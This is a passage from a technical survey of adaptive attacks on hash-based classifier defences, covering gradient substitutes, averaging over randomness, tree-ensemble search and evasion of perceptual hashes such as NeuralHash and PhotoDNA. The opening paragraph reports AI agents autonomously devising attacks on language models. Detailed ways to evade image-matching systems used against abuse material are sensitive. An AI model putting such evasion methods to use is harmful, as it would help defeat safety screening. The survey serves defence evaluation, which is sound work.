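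Agents can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they repeatedly proposed, coded and tested attacks on language models without human help, and their methods outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

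## Attacks that work through a hash

An evaluator who knows that a classifier reads hashed inputs can attack the hash and the network together, using a method that suits the hash. Ordinary gradients pass through bit sampling. Hyperplane and grid hashes jump between values, so the evaluator has to replace them with a smooth approximation to get useful gradients. With decision trees, the evaluator can search the trees' regions directly. Attacks without gradients can work on any of these hashes, but they need many queries where small changes to the input leave the output the same.

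### Bit sampling

A bit-sampling layer fills each position $j$ of the hash with a copy of some input coordinate $i_j$, so $z_j = x_{i_j}$. By the chain rule, the gradient for an input coordinate is the sum of the gradients at all its copies:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j \,:\, i_j = i} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}.$$

If the layer drew a feature three times and the gradients at the copies are 0.20, −0.05 and 0.10, the feature's gradient is their sum, 0.25. Standard software computes this sum automatically. With these gradients, the evaluator can run Grosse and colleagues' attack on malware detectors, which adds one feature at a time. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but adding a feature changes its value from 0 to 1, so it is worth trying the best few candidates on the real network before choosing one.

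An attack on HashTran-DNN also has to get past its autoencoder, which rejects unusual apps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, including one with a detector that rejected images whose scores shifted too much under random noise. The researchers looked for a perturbation that would give the attacked image the same scores as an ordinary image from another class, rather than one that increased the loss. This always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17 percent of the results from the simpler version of the attack, and none when the researchers also averaged over the noise. Someone attacking HashTran-DNN could similarly imitate the hidden-layer values of a benign app that the autoencoder accepts.

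### A smooth substitute on the way back

For a piecewise-constant hash $T$, the chain rule gives zero. BPDA gets around this by using the true hash when computing the output and the slopes of a smooth function $g \approx T$ when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L \approx J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z = T(x)},$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of slopes of $g$. Athalye and colleagues tried using the substitute in both directions and found that this was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. A search that only ever sees the smooth function can end at a point that fools the smooth function but not the hash.

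For hyperplanes, a natural substitute is the sigmoid $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $a_i$ perpendicular to hyperplane $i$,

$$g_i(x) = \sigma(\beta\, a_i \cdot x), \qquad \nabla g_i(x) = \beta\, g_i(x)\,\bigl(1 - g_i(x)\bigr)\, a_i.$$

The sharpness $\beta$ controls how quickly a hyperplane's influence fades with distance.

For rounding, Chen and colleagues used a soft version of the nearest code. With codes $c_1, \ldots, c_k$,

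$$g(x_i) = \frac{\sum_t c_t\, e^{-\alpha |x_i - c_t|}}{\sum_t e^{-\alpha |x_i - c_t|}}.$$

This is a weighted average that gives nearer codes more weight, and it approaches true rounding as $\alpha$ grows. A grid hash can use the same formula, with the centres of its intervals as codes. If the network instead takes a 0-or-1 marker for each interval as input, each code's share of the total weight can replace its marker.

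With only the codes 0 and 1, the formula reduces to $\sigma(\alpha(2x_i - 1))$. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = 10$ on MNIST. The slope is then 5 for a pixel at the cutoff of 0.5 and 0.007 for a pixel at 0.1. This weighting is sensible because a pixel at 0.1 can't reach the cutoff with a budget of 0.3.

### An example with three hyperplanes

Take an input with two coordinates, $x = (0.5, 0.2)$, and three hyperplanes (lines, in two dimensions) with

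$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = (0, 1), \qquad a_3 = (1, -1).$$

The products $a_i \cdot x$ are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the hash is 111. Suppose the classifier computes

$$s = z_1 + 2z_2 + z_3 - 2.5$$

from the three bits and outputs label A if $s$ is positive. Here $s = 1.5$. The attacker wants to make it negative with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3. The true gradient is zero.

With $\beta = 5$, the sigmoid slopes $\beta g_i(1 - g_i)$ are 0.351, 0.983 and 0.746. The gradient of $s$ with respect to the bits is $(1, 2, 1)$, so BPDA gives

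$$1(0.351)(1,0) + 2(0.983)(0,1) + 1(0.746)(1,-1) = (1.10,\ 1.22).$$

The attacker moves 0.1 in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

| Step | Input | Hash | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.200) | 111 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (0.433, 0.126) | 111 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.372, 0.046) | 111 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0.314, −0.035) | 101 | −0.5 |

The first two steps don't change the score, but the substitute still gives a direction towards a useful border. The third step crosses that border, at a total distance of just under 0.3.

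The choice of $\beta$ matters even here. If $\beta$ is close to 0, all three hyperplanes count as equally near, and the gradient points along $(2, 1)$. A step of 0.3 against the gradient leads to $(0.232, 0.066)$, where the hash is still 111, so the attack fails. With $\beta = 100$, the gradient vanishes because of the rounding error described earlier. Computing the slope as $\beta\,\sigma(t)\,\sigma(-t)$ avoids the rounding error, and the attack then moves almost straight towards the second hyperplane, which is only 0.2 away. An evaluator should therefore try several values of $\beta$ before concluding that BPDA has failed.

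### Does the output have to resemble the input?

The simplest substitute is the identity function, which treats preprocessing as if it did nothing. This works when the output looks like the input, as with JPEG compression. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, treated this resemblance as a requirement of BPDA. They concluded that a preprocessor could defeat BPDA by changing the image a lot while preserving the label. Their preprocessor combined a form of JPEG compression with a random distortion that stretches and squeezes parts of the image.

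A hash would pass their test easily, since 64 bits look nothing like a photograph. But the general form of BPDA only requires the substitute to resemble the preprocessor. Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of bits, had already provided a counterexample. For level $k$ of $l$, Athalye and colleagues replaced the bit with

$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

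Rounding any positive value of $\hat\tau_k$ up to 1 gives the true bit. The slope of $\hat\tau_k$ is 1 for each level that the colour value exceeds and 0 for the others. With this substitute, BPDA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1 percent at a budget of 0.015 and to 0 percent at 0.031. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 30 percent, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The network had trained against the designers' weaker attack and had not learned to resist BPDA.

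Qiu and colleagues tested their defence on 100 ImageNet photographs with attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. BPDA combined with averaging over the random distortion succeeded on 7 percent of them. They then tried their own attack, which optimised against the distortion alone until a result also worked after compression. It succeeded on half the images after 59 rounds and on 90 percent after 7,424. They considered this impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. Athalye and colleagues reject that kind of argument, saying that a slower attack does not make a classifier more robust. Repeating the compression three times kept this attack's success rate below 50 percent for 10,000 rounds, but the attack still made no use of the compression step's structure.

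The same group, Zeng, Qiu and colleagues, made a similar case in *A Data Augmentation-based Defense Method Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks* for a second defence, which randomly shifts, rotates and scales the image. They report accuracy of around 80 percent after 50 rounds of BPDA. But once the random numbers are fixed, this preprocessor only copies pixels to new places, much as bit sampling does, so an attacker can differentiate through it exactly and doesn't need BPDA.

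### When the substitute is poor

A bad substitute can make a defence look far stronger than it is. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) showed this on BaRT, which applies a random series of image transformations. BaRT's designers had evaluated it with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and attacked it with different gradients, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 on Imagenette. The table gives accuracy in percent.

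| Gradient used for the transformations | 26 transformations | The 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Trained networks for most, identity for a few | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity for all | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where possible, trained networks elsewhere | 25.2 | – |
| Exact for all | – | 26.1 |

The trained networks did worse than simply ignoring the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of the imitation network depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions, so the network couldn't imitate a crop that moves pixels much further across a 224-pixel-wide image. The networks had also trained on unmodified images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already changed. And in a chain of transformations, one bad gradient can make the product of all the gradients inaccurate.

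For a hyperplane or grid hash, the evaluator can avoid most of this. The product $a_i \cdot x$ is linear, so its gradient is exact, and only the final jump needs a substitute, which requires no training. The result is still approximate, because the sigmoid gives some influence to hyperplanes the attacker can't reach, and the network's gradient measures the effect of a small change in a bit that can only flip completely. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients.

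### Averaging over random draws

If the defender draws a hash once and the attacker knows it, there is nothing to average. If the defender draws a new one for every input, the attacker needs a perturbation that works for most draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for one by averaging gradients over $n$ sampled draws $T_1, \ldots, T_n$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_T\bigl[L(T(x))\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{r=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(T_r(x)).$$

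This assumes that the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, which is false for functions with jumps. Plain EOT therefore returns a zero gradient for a hyperplane or grid hash, as in the earlier example of a randomly shifted grid. The attacker first has to substitute another function for the hash in each draw. The identity works particularly well for that grid because its slope equals that of the average output.

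*PurSAMERE* (2026) tests a randomised image purifier against two attackers. One knows the random seed and uses BPDA alone, while the other averages over 20 independent runs at each step. Anyone evaluating a random hash should likewise state which of the two attackers they assume.

EOT can be weak even with exact gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues took a defence made only of differentiable transformations, tuned it to be as robust as possible, and attacked it on Imagenette. Accuracy was 70.8 percent under plain EOT, 85.5 percent under AutoAttack with EOT, and 6.3 percent under their own attack. Their attack averaged the network's scores over the random draws before computing the loss, used a loss that is linear in those scores, and gave more weight to gradients passing through the network's shortcut connections. These three changes reduced the variance of the gradients. The attack also combined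 several momentum terms, which carry earlier steps forward. Without momentum, it left accuracy at 51 percent.

The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where plain EOT reduced accuracy to 33.8 percent and the new attack reduced it to 29.9 percent. Averaging over freshly drawn hyperplanes is likely to be noisy too, since each draw pushes the input in different random directions. An evaluator should increase the number of draws and iterations until accuracy stops falling. Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand iterations.

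### Flat regions and larger steps

An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can estimate a gradient by adding noise $\delta$ to the input and observing how the loss responds. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(x + \delta)\bigr] = \frac{1}{s^2}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(x + \delta)\,\delta\bigr].$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of $L$, so the formula also holds for a function with jumps. However, noise that stays inside a bucket never changes the loss, so the attacker learns nothing from it. In the earlier example of a CIFAR-10 photograph behind 64 hyperplanes, a random step of length 0.01 has less than a 1 percent chance of flipping any of the bits. Noise with $s = 8/255$ has a length of about 1.7 and flips at least one bit about 70 percent of the time. The attacker uses this larger noise only to choose a direction,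 so the final perturbation can stay within a much smaller budget.

Tramèr and colleagues used large noise to break *k-winners-take-all*, a defence inside the network that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to 0. It is related to winner-take-all hashing, which records the position of the largest of several randomly chosen coordinates. Tiny changes to the input alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another. The gradient exists on each plateau but gives no information about the next. The designers reported 13.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 50.0 percent with adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. They did not test attacks that query the target's scores or labels.

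When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial inputs by chance. They then ran 100 steps, averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0 percent and 0.16 percent. They introduce this as a black-box approach, but their formula averages the true gradients at the noisy points. It would not work on a hyperplane hash, because those gradients are all zero. The attacker would have to use the scores instead, as in the formula above, or use BPDA.

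Label-only attacks need even less information. They typically start from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and move towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues say that such attacks can match gradient attacks if run until they converge. On decision trees they often stop too early, because the border between labels is stepped and a small move along it may bring the input no closer to the original.

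### Exact search over decision trees

Trees need no substitute gradient, because an attacker can work with their regions directly. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find the smallest perturbation that changes the label of a tree ensemble, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many trees. They write the problem as a mixed integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints and allows some variables to take only whole values. It has the following parts:

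1. One 0-or-1 variable $p$ for each question that the trees ask, with constraints that keep the answers consistent. If a value is below 1, for example, it must also be below 2.
2. One variable $l$ for each leaf. In every tree, exactly one leaf has $l = 1$, and it has to agree with the answers along its path.
3. A constraint that the sum of the chosen leaves' values falls on the wrong side of the threshold.
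4. The distance to the original input, as a weighted sum of the answers. This is what the solver minimises.

Their small example has one tree and the input $(0, 3)$. If $x_0 < 2$, the tree returns −2 when $x_0 < 1$ and 1 otherwise. If $x_0 \geq 2$, it returns −1 when $x_1 < 1$ and 2 otherwise. The input gets −2, and the attacker wants a value of at least 0. Raising $x_0$ to 1 produces a value of 1 at a distance of 1. Raising it to 2 would also work but is twice as far, so the solver raises it only to 1.

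*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver finds the program infeasible, no adversarial input exists. A failed gradient attack doesn't prove this. However, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Kantchelian and colleagues solved it for ordinary boosted trees and random forests that separate handwritten 2s from 6s, and these models were the most fragile of those they compared. But for a version trained on adversarial digits, the solver was still searching after a day.

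### Moving from region to region

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, give up the guarantee for speed. They describe an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches in all the trees. The inputs that share a tuple form a box, and the classifier's output is constant on it. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start in a box with the wrong label.
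2. Find the point in this box closest to the original input, which takes one simple calculation per coordinate.
3. List the boxes that differ from the current one in a single tree's leaf. Only trees with a border at the current point can lead closer to the original.
4. Among those that still have the wrong label, move to the box closest to the original.
5. Stop when no such box is closer.

A single step can cross a large flat region and change several coordinates at once. Restricting each step to one coordinate made the perturbations about twice as large on MNIST.

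On an MNIST model with 200 trees per class, the search took 0.237 seconds per digit, while the integer program took 375 seconds. The search found perturbations 2.07 times the smallest possible, measured in $\ell_\infty$. Two label-only attacks, HSJA and SignOPT, needed perturbations 8.36 and 13.93 times the smallest possible and also took longer. An evaluator who used only these two would have thought the trees several times more robust than they are.

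Both searches would need changes for the tree hash in HashTran-DNN, which passes the leaves to a neural network instead of adding up fixed values. The integer program would have to describe the network too. For a network of ReLU neurons, which output either their input or 0, this takes one more 0-or-1 variable per neuron whose state can change. The 2,048 trees of 8 leaves already require 16,384 leaf variables, so finding an exact answer may take too much computation. The region search can run the network on each neighbouring tuple, but each step would take more computation.

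Trees over yes-or-no features also have a convenient substitute for BPDA. Suppose an app reaches a leaf if it has features 2 and 4 but lacks feature 9. The marker for that leaf is

$$u = x_2\, x_4\, (1 - x_9),$$

which is a smooth function when the features are treated as real numbers. If the app has feature 4 and lacks the other two, then $u = 0$ and the slope with respect to $x_2$ is 1, which is exactly how much $u$ changes when the attacker adds feature 2. Li and colleagues describe their tree hash as non-differentiable, but this formula lets one backward pass estimate the effect of every possible addition. It covers only the three questions on an app's current path through each tree, so the attacker has to recompute it after each change.

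### Results from 2025 and 2026

BPDA still defeats simple preprocessing in recent evaluations. In *DRIFT*, JPEG compression left 0 percent accuracy on four ImageNet models under BPDA with EOT at a budget of 4/255. The paper's own defence, which uses differentiable transformations, kept about 60 percent accuracy on one of those models. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) reports that SOAP, an earlier image purification method, kept 3.6 and 11.3 percent accuracy on two CIFAR-10 networks under BPDA.

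Some newer defences have much higher reported accuracy under attack. *DIGN* (2026), which adds noise to an image and then filters it, kept 75.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA and 75.7 percent under Square, the random-search attack in AutoAttack. BPDA uses gradients and Square doesn't, so the similar results are some evidence against gradient masking. But the BPDA attack took only 20 steps, with no random start and with the noise switched off, and Square had 5,000 queries per image. Sitawarin and colleagues gained a lot from longer attacks with lower variance, so both figures could still be well above the true robust accuracy.

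Attackers still choose a substitute by trial and error. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacks compression-based image defences with two substitutes, the identity function and a neural network trained to imitate the compressor, and uses whichever works better on each defence. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) replaces a step-like part of its own detector with a smooth one, and runs a query attack to check for gradient masking. Under the gradient attack, the detector alone had only 21 to 23 percent robust accuracy when tuned to reject 5 percent of clean images.

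These tests are often limited by how much computation they need. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the identity because exact gradients through a diffusion model, which cleans the image in many small steps, take too much time and memory. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) leaves one competing defence out of its adaptive tests because each evaluation requires three passes through a diffusion model. Tests of a hashing defence can use thousands of steps and draws, because applying 64 hyperplanes to a CIFAR-10 image takes fewer than 200,000 multiplications.

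### Attacks tried on hashed classifiers

HashTran-DNN is the clearest example of an LSH layer in front of a neural network. The table shows which of these attacks its designers tried.

| Attack | Used in the HashTran-DNN experiments? | Closest test on another system |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from an unhashed network | yes | – |
| Exact gradient, summed over copies | no | ordinary networks |
| BPDA | no | rounding, thermometer encoding |
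| EOT | no, since the hash is fixed | random image transformations |
| Integer program or region search | no | tree ensembles without a network on top |
| Queries for scores or labels | no | tree ensembles, noise-based defences |

Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and that success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

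The missing test on bit sampling would take little compute. Adding ten features one at a time to each of the 496 apps requires 4,960 gradient computations, about a sixteenth of the number in one pass over the network's training set.

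## Perceptual hashes under attack

Online platforms use perceptual hashes to find copies of known images, and security researchers have been attacking these hashes for years. Wu and colleagues fed a perceptual hash to a network alongside their image classifier. Some perceptual hashes end with the same random-hyperplane step as an LSH defence, so attacks on them show what happens to this kind of hash when someone tries to change it.

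### How NeuralHash matches images

A platform stores the hashes of images it wants to recognise, such as known child abuse material or copyrighted photographs, and compares each upload with them. Compression and resizing can change a few bits, so the platform usually accepts a match up to a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{d_H(h(x), h(r))}{k} \le \tau,$$

where $x$ is the upload, $r$ is the stored image, $k$ is the number of bits and $d_H$ is Hamming distance.

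Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 as a way to check photographs on users' own devices before they reached its iCloud service. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted it from a Mac. It has three steps:

1. Resize the image to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. Run a neural network that turns the image into a feature vector of 128 numbers. Struppek and colleagues describe its training as contrastive, which means that altered copies of an image should get close vectors and different images distant ones.
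3. Record on which side of each of 96 hyperplanes the vector lies. This gives 96 bits.

The LSH guarantee applies only to the last step, where it relates the number of differing bits to the angle between two feature vectors. As with the image tokenizers, a small change in the pixels may still move a feature vector a long way. The hyperplanes also have to be the same on every device for hashes to be comparable, so an attacker who has the software has the hyperplanes.

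### Changing a hash and changing a label

Someone attacking a matching system may want to alter a known image until its hash no longer matches, or to force a collision, in which a harmless image gets the same hash as a stored one and sets off a false alarm.

An attack that stops an image's hash from matching the original's is weak evidence that a classifier reading the hash can be fooled, because the label can stay the same when many bits change, as it did when most of TiTok's tokens changed. A forced collision is much stronger evidence. If an attacker gives a photograph of a car exactly the same hash as a photograph of a dog, any classifier that reads only the hash has to give both the same label. Training the classifier to tolerate flipped bits doesn't help, because the two inputs are identical.

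### White-box attacks on NeuralHash

Struppek and colleagues used gradients to attack NeuralHash on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. To force collisions, they hashed 20,580 dog pictures and gave each photograph the closest of these hashes as its target. They reached the exact target for 90.8 percent of the photographs. A classifier that takes only the 96-bit hash as input and labels the dog pictures correctly would label those 90.8 percent as dogs too.

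These changes were larger than attacks on image classifiers are usually allowed. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, their average $\ell_2$ length was 10.4, or about 4 of 255 brightness levels per colour value. The most altered value moved by about 40 levels on average, five times the common $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, so the result doesn't measure robust accuracy at that limit.

Changing at least one bit was far easier. The main attack did this for every photograph, and on average no colour value moved by more than about half a brightness level. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file could undo some changes that small, and one flipped bit would rarely affect a matcher with a threshold. But the attack also succeeded on every photograph when it had to flip more than half of the bits, about as many as differ between unrelated images. Those altered photographs still averaged 0.96 on SSIM, a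 measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the hashes alone. It identified the correct ImageNet class, out of 1,000, for 4.3 percent of images, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Apple did not design the hash for classification, and a longer hash trained for that purpose should do better. Even so, a hash can lose most of the information a classifier needs and still be easy to manipulate.

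### The network or the hashing step

Struppek and colleagues blame the neural network that extracts the features. They did not test the network and the hyperplanes separately, but Wong, Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London did so for another system in a 2022 blog post. The Imperial group took the winning network from a Facebook competition on detecting copied images and matched images in two ways, by comparing the network's feature vectors directly and by comparing 256-bit LSH hashes of them. They chose thresholds that gave both methods the same rate of false matches.

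Their attack escaped detection on all 100 test images, with or without hashing. At the strictest threshold, 71 percent of the altered images stayed within a distance of 0.1 per pixel from the original when the network was used without hashing, and 73 percent did with hashing. At the loosest threshold, the figures were 31 and 43 percent. The network was already vulnerable, and hashing its output gave no protection. Hashing even seems to have made the attack easier at the loosest threshold.

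Hyperplanes can make an attack easier because the attacker can aim for the nearest ones. Suppose an attacker could steer NeuralHash's feature vector freely and the hyperplanes were drawn at random. By a calculation like the one for 64 hyperplanes, turning the vector about 17 degrees would be enough to flip the nearest 48 of the 96 bits. An attacker who didn't know the hyperplanes would flip only about 9 bits on average with a 17-degree turn, and would need a 90-degree turn to flip half. The size of the pixel change needed to produce such a turn depends on the network.

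*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (Bhatia and Meng, 2022) reports a weakness that an attacker can use without gradients. As one image was gradually blended into another, the share of matching hash bits changed almost linearly. An attacker who can query the hash can therefore count the changed bits to see whether an attack is making progress, even though each bit still jumps between 0 and 1. A classifier's score could leak similar information if it changes gradually with the number of flipped bits.

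They proposed applying the cryptographic hash SHA-256 to the 96 bits. This hid how close two hashes were, which made it much harder to create an image whose hash nearly matched a target. But they did not expect it to stop an attacker from avoiding an exact match, because any change in the 96 bits also changes the SHA-256 value. A classifier also could not learn anything useful from SHA-256 values.

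### Black-box attacks and the matching threshold

Black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the software, have had mixed success. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) reports that such attacks on older, hand-designed perceptual hashes succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of images. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) objects that such studies allowed too many queries or too much distortion, or counted too small a change in the hash as a success.

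The tests covered Microsoft's PhotoDNA (1,152 bits), Meta's PDQ (256 bits) and a newer version of NeuralHash. The attackers could see the hash of each image they submitted but not how the system computed it. They could make at most 5,000 queries per image, and the distortion they could add was limited. The table shows the percentage of 100 ImageNet photographs on which the best of six attacks succeeded, by the share of bits that had to change.

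| Share of bits to change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 64 | 99 |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 77 |
| 30% | 92 | 1 | 28 |
| 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Madden and colleagues consider 30 percent the realistic threshold because the hashes of most pairs of different images differ in a larger share of their bits. They conclude that the three hashes are notably robust, but that description hardly fits PhotoDNA, though it does fit PDQ. Every attack failed when attackers had to bring a hash within 10 percent of a chosen target.

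These failures depend on how many queries and how much distortion the attacker is allowed. Madden and colleagues report that the attack by Jain and co-workers changed 30 percent of PDQ's bits for 73 percent of images, with up to 8 million queries. They also cite *Squint Hard Enough*, in which Prokos, Fendley and colleagues brought PhotoDNA hashes within 30 percent of a target for 83 percent of images, using about 2 million queries and more distortion.

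A threshold of 30 percent would be too high for a classifier. A matcher only has to keep unrelated images more than $\tau$ away from a stored hash. For a classifier to keep its label when any share $t$ of the bits flips, images with different labels need hashes more than $2t$ apart. Otherwise some hash lies within $t$ of both, and the classifier would have to give it two labels. Unrelated images differ in about half of their bits, so $t$ has to be below 25 percent for a typical pair. At that limit, the best attack in the table succeeds against NeuralHash somewhere between 28 and 77 percent of the time, although not every change of that size would alter a label.

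Madden and colleagues left out white-box attacks because companies keep the details of their systems secret, but PhotoDNA's details did not stay secret. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function that matched PhotoDNA's outputs on a large set of test images. The function is piecewise linear and differentiable, so it has ordinary gradients. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the paper's attacks work on the version in use.

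An attacker may not need to know the target's design. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, reports that changes that confuse one perceptual hash are likely to confuse many others. This is one more reason to test HashTran-DNN with a hashed surrogate.

### Flipping hash bits at random

Madden and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the system flips a randomly chosen share of the hash bits. With 10 percent flipped, the best attack's success rate at the 30 percent threshold fell from 92 to 27 percent on PhotoDNA and from 28 to 2 percent on NeuralHash. Flipping 20 or 30 percent did not lower the PhotoDNA rate further. At the 10 percent threshold, attacks on PhotoDNA still succeeded every time.

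The defence makes it harder to estimate a gradient from queries, so it is a form of gradient masking. Madden and colleagues report no attack adapted to it. If the system draws new flips for every query, an attacker can repeat each query and take the most common value of each bit. With 10 percent of bits flipped, nine repetitions would leave each bit wrong less than once in a thousand times, but the attack would need nine times as many queries. A white-box attacker could compute the hash without the flips.

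A classifier that used the hashes would also have to tolerate the random flips on every input, attacked or not, and could then tolerate fewer flips by an attacker.

### DualShield on eight hashes

In August 2026, a team from Singapore and South Korea published a defence with a proof attached. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested DualShield on eight perceptual hashes that use neural networks. It leaves the hash unchanged and adds two measures:

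- **Smoothing** adds fresh random noise to the stored image and the upload, compares their hashes, and repeats this many times. The majority decides whether the images match.
- **Hardening** alters an image slightly before its owner publishes it, so that later copies match more reliably. An attacker only ever gets the hardened version.

The white-box attacker knew the hash, the threshold and the defence, and could change an image by up to 40, 90 or 180 in $\ell_2$ distance. The images had 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, with values from 0 to 1, so these limits allow an average change of about 12, 26 or 52 per colour value on a 0 to 255 scale. At 180, the attacked images were badly degraded, with an average SSIM of about 0.2. The table gives the percentage of attacks that escaped a match at each of the three limits, in ascending order. The last column gives the percentage of unrelated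 pairs that matched with both measures in place.

| Hash | Unprotected | Smoothing only | Smoothing and hardening | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100, 100, 100 | 43.7, 76.0, 94.3 | 0, 1.7, 60.0 | 0 |
| DINOHash | 100, 100, 100 | 23.3, 54.7, 81.3 | 0, 2.7, 39.3 | 0 |
| HybridHash | 100, 100, 100 | 3.3, 21.7, 40.7 | 0, 0, 3.0 | 0.3 |
| SSCD | 100, 100, 100 | 56.0, 85.0, 98.7 | 0, 0, 10.0 | 0 |
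| SimDINO | 100, 100, 100 | 64.7, 86.7, 99.3 | 0.7, 32.0, 98.3 | 0 |
| ViT2Hash | 100, 100, 100 | 13.0, 37.0, 72.0 | 0, 0.3, 35.7 | 0 |
| C-PDNA | 82.7, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 5.7 |
| C-PDQ | 84.7, 99.3, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 100 |

Robustness figures should be reported with a measure of how well the hash tells images apart, as C-PDQ shows. No attack on the protected version succeeded, but all 2,000 pairs of unrelated images also matched, so the system could not distinguish between images. Those pairs also matched without protection, yet an attacker with the smallest budget could still break a match 84.7 percent of the time. Collisions between ordinary, unrelated images therefore don't show that a hash is stable against deliberate changes.

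The high success rates on unprotected hashes also need to be read with the attack budgets in mind. In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), Singhi, Yadav and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a perceptual hash extremely difficult to attack, even for someone with the network's weights. DINOHash, from an overlapping team that set out to learn adversarially robust hashes, failed every time without DualShield. This doesn't contradict the paper's claim, because even the smallest DualShield budget is larger than the attacks the paper describes as typical. Those change each value by less than 8/255, which on images of this size is an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 28.

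DualShield's certificates cover much smaller changes than its attacks allow. The average certified radius was 0.2987 for NeuralHash and 0.2993 for the other seven hashes. The smallest attack budget is more than 130 times these radii. A radius of 0.2993 covers a change of one brightness level in about 5,800 of an image's 786,432 colour values.

With the noise level and 5,000 samples that Sun and colleagues used, their procedure cannot certify a radius above 0.2993, even if every noisy pair matches. The seven equal radii therefore do not mean that the hashes are equally robust. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 0.36. C-PDQ also reaches 0.2993 because it accepts nearly everything, which makes a matcher easy to certify.

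For perturbations larger than the certified radius but within the attack budgets, the only evidence of robustness is that attacks failed. The white-box attack was PGD with 300 steps and three restarts. Sun and colleagues describe averaging over the noise when hardening images, but not when attacking them. Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks on randomised defences can improve greatly when they handle the randomness better, so the true success rates may be higher than reported.

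Most classifiers could not use DualShield's hardening, because it requires the defender to alter the image before the attacker gets it, whereas a malware author or someone uploading a new photograph starts from their own input. Across all eight hashes and three budgets, white-box attacks succeeded an average of 43.8 percent of the time without hardening and 11.8 percent with it. For black-box attacks, smoothing alone reduced the average only from 20.6 to 18.0 percent, and adding hardening reduced it to 1.3 percent.

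## Guarantees from averaging over many random hashes

Attacks on a fixed hash work because the attacker chooses the altered input after the defender has drawn the hash. A defender can reverse this order by drawing new hashes after each input arrives, then classifying the input under each hash and returning the most common label. The defender can then prove robustness using the collision probability, which is not useful for analysing a fixed hash under attack.

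### From collision probability to vote share

Let $T$ be a random hash and $f$ a classifier that reads $T(x)$ and may also know which hash was drawn. The vote share of a label $c$ is

$$p_c(x) = \Pr_T\left[f(T(x)) = c\right],$$

and the defender returns the label with the largest share. Now compare $x$ with an altered input $x'$ under the same draw. If $T(x) = T(x')$, then $f$ casts the same vote for both. Votes can differ only in draws where the hashes differ, so for every label

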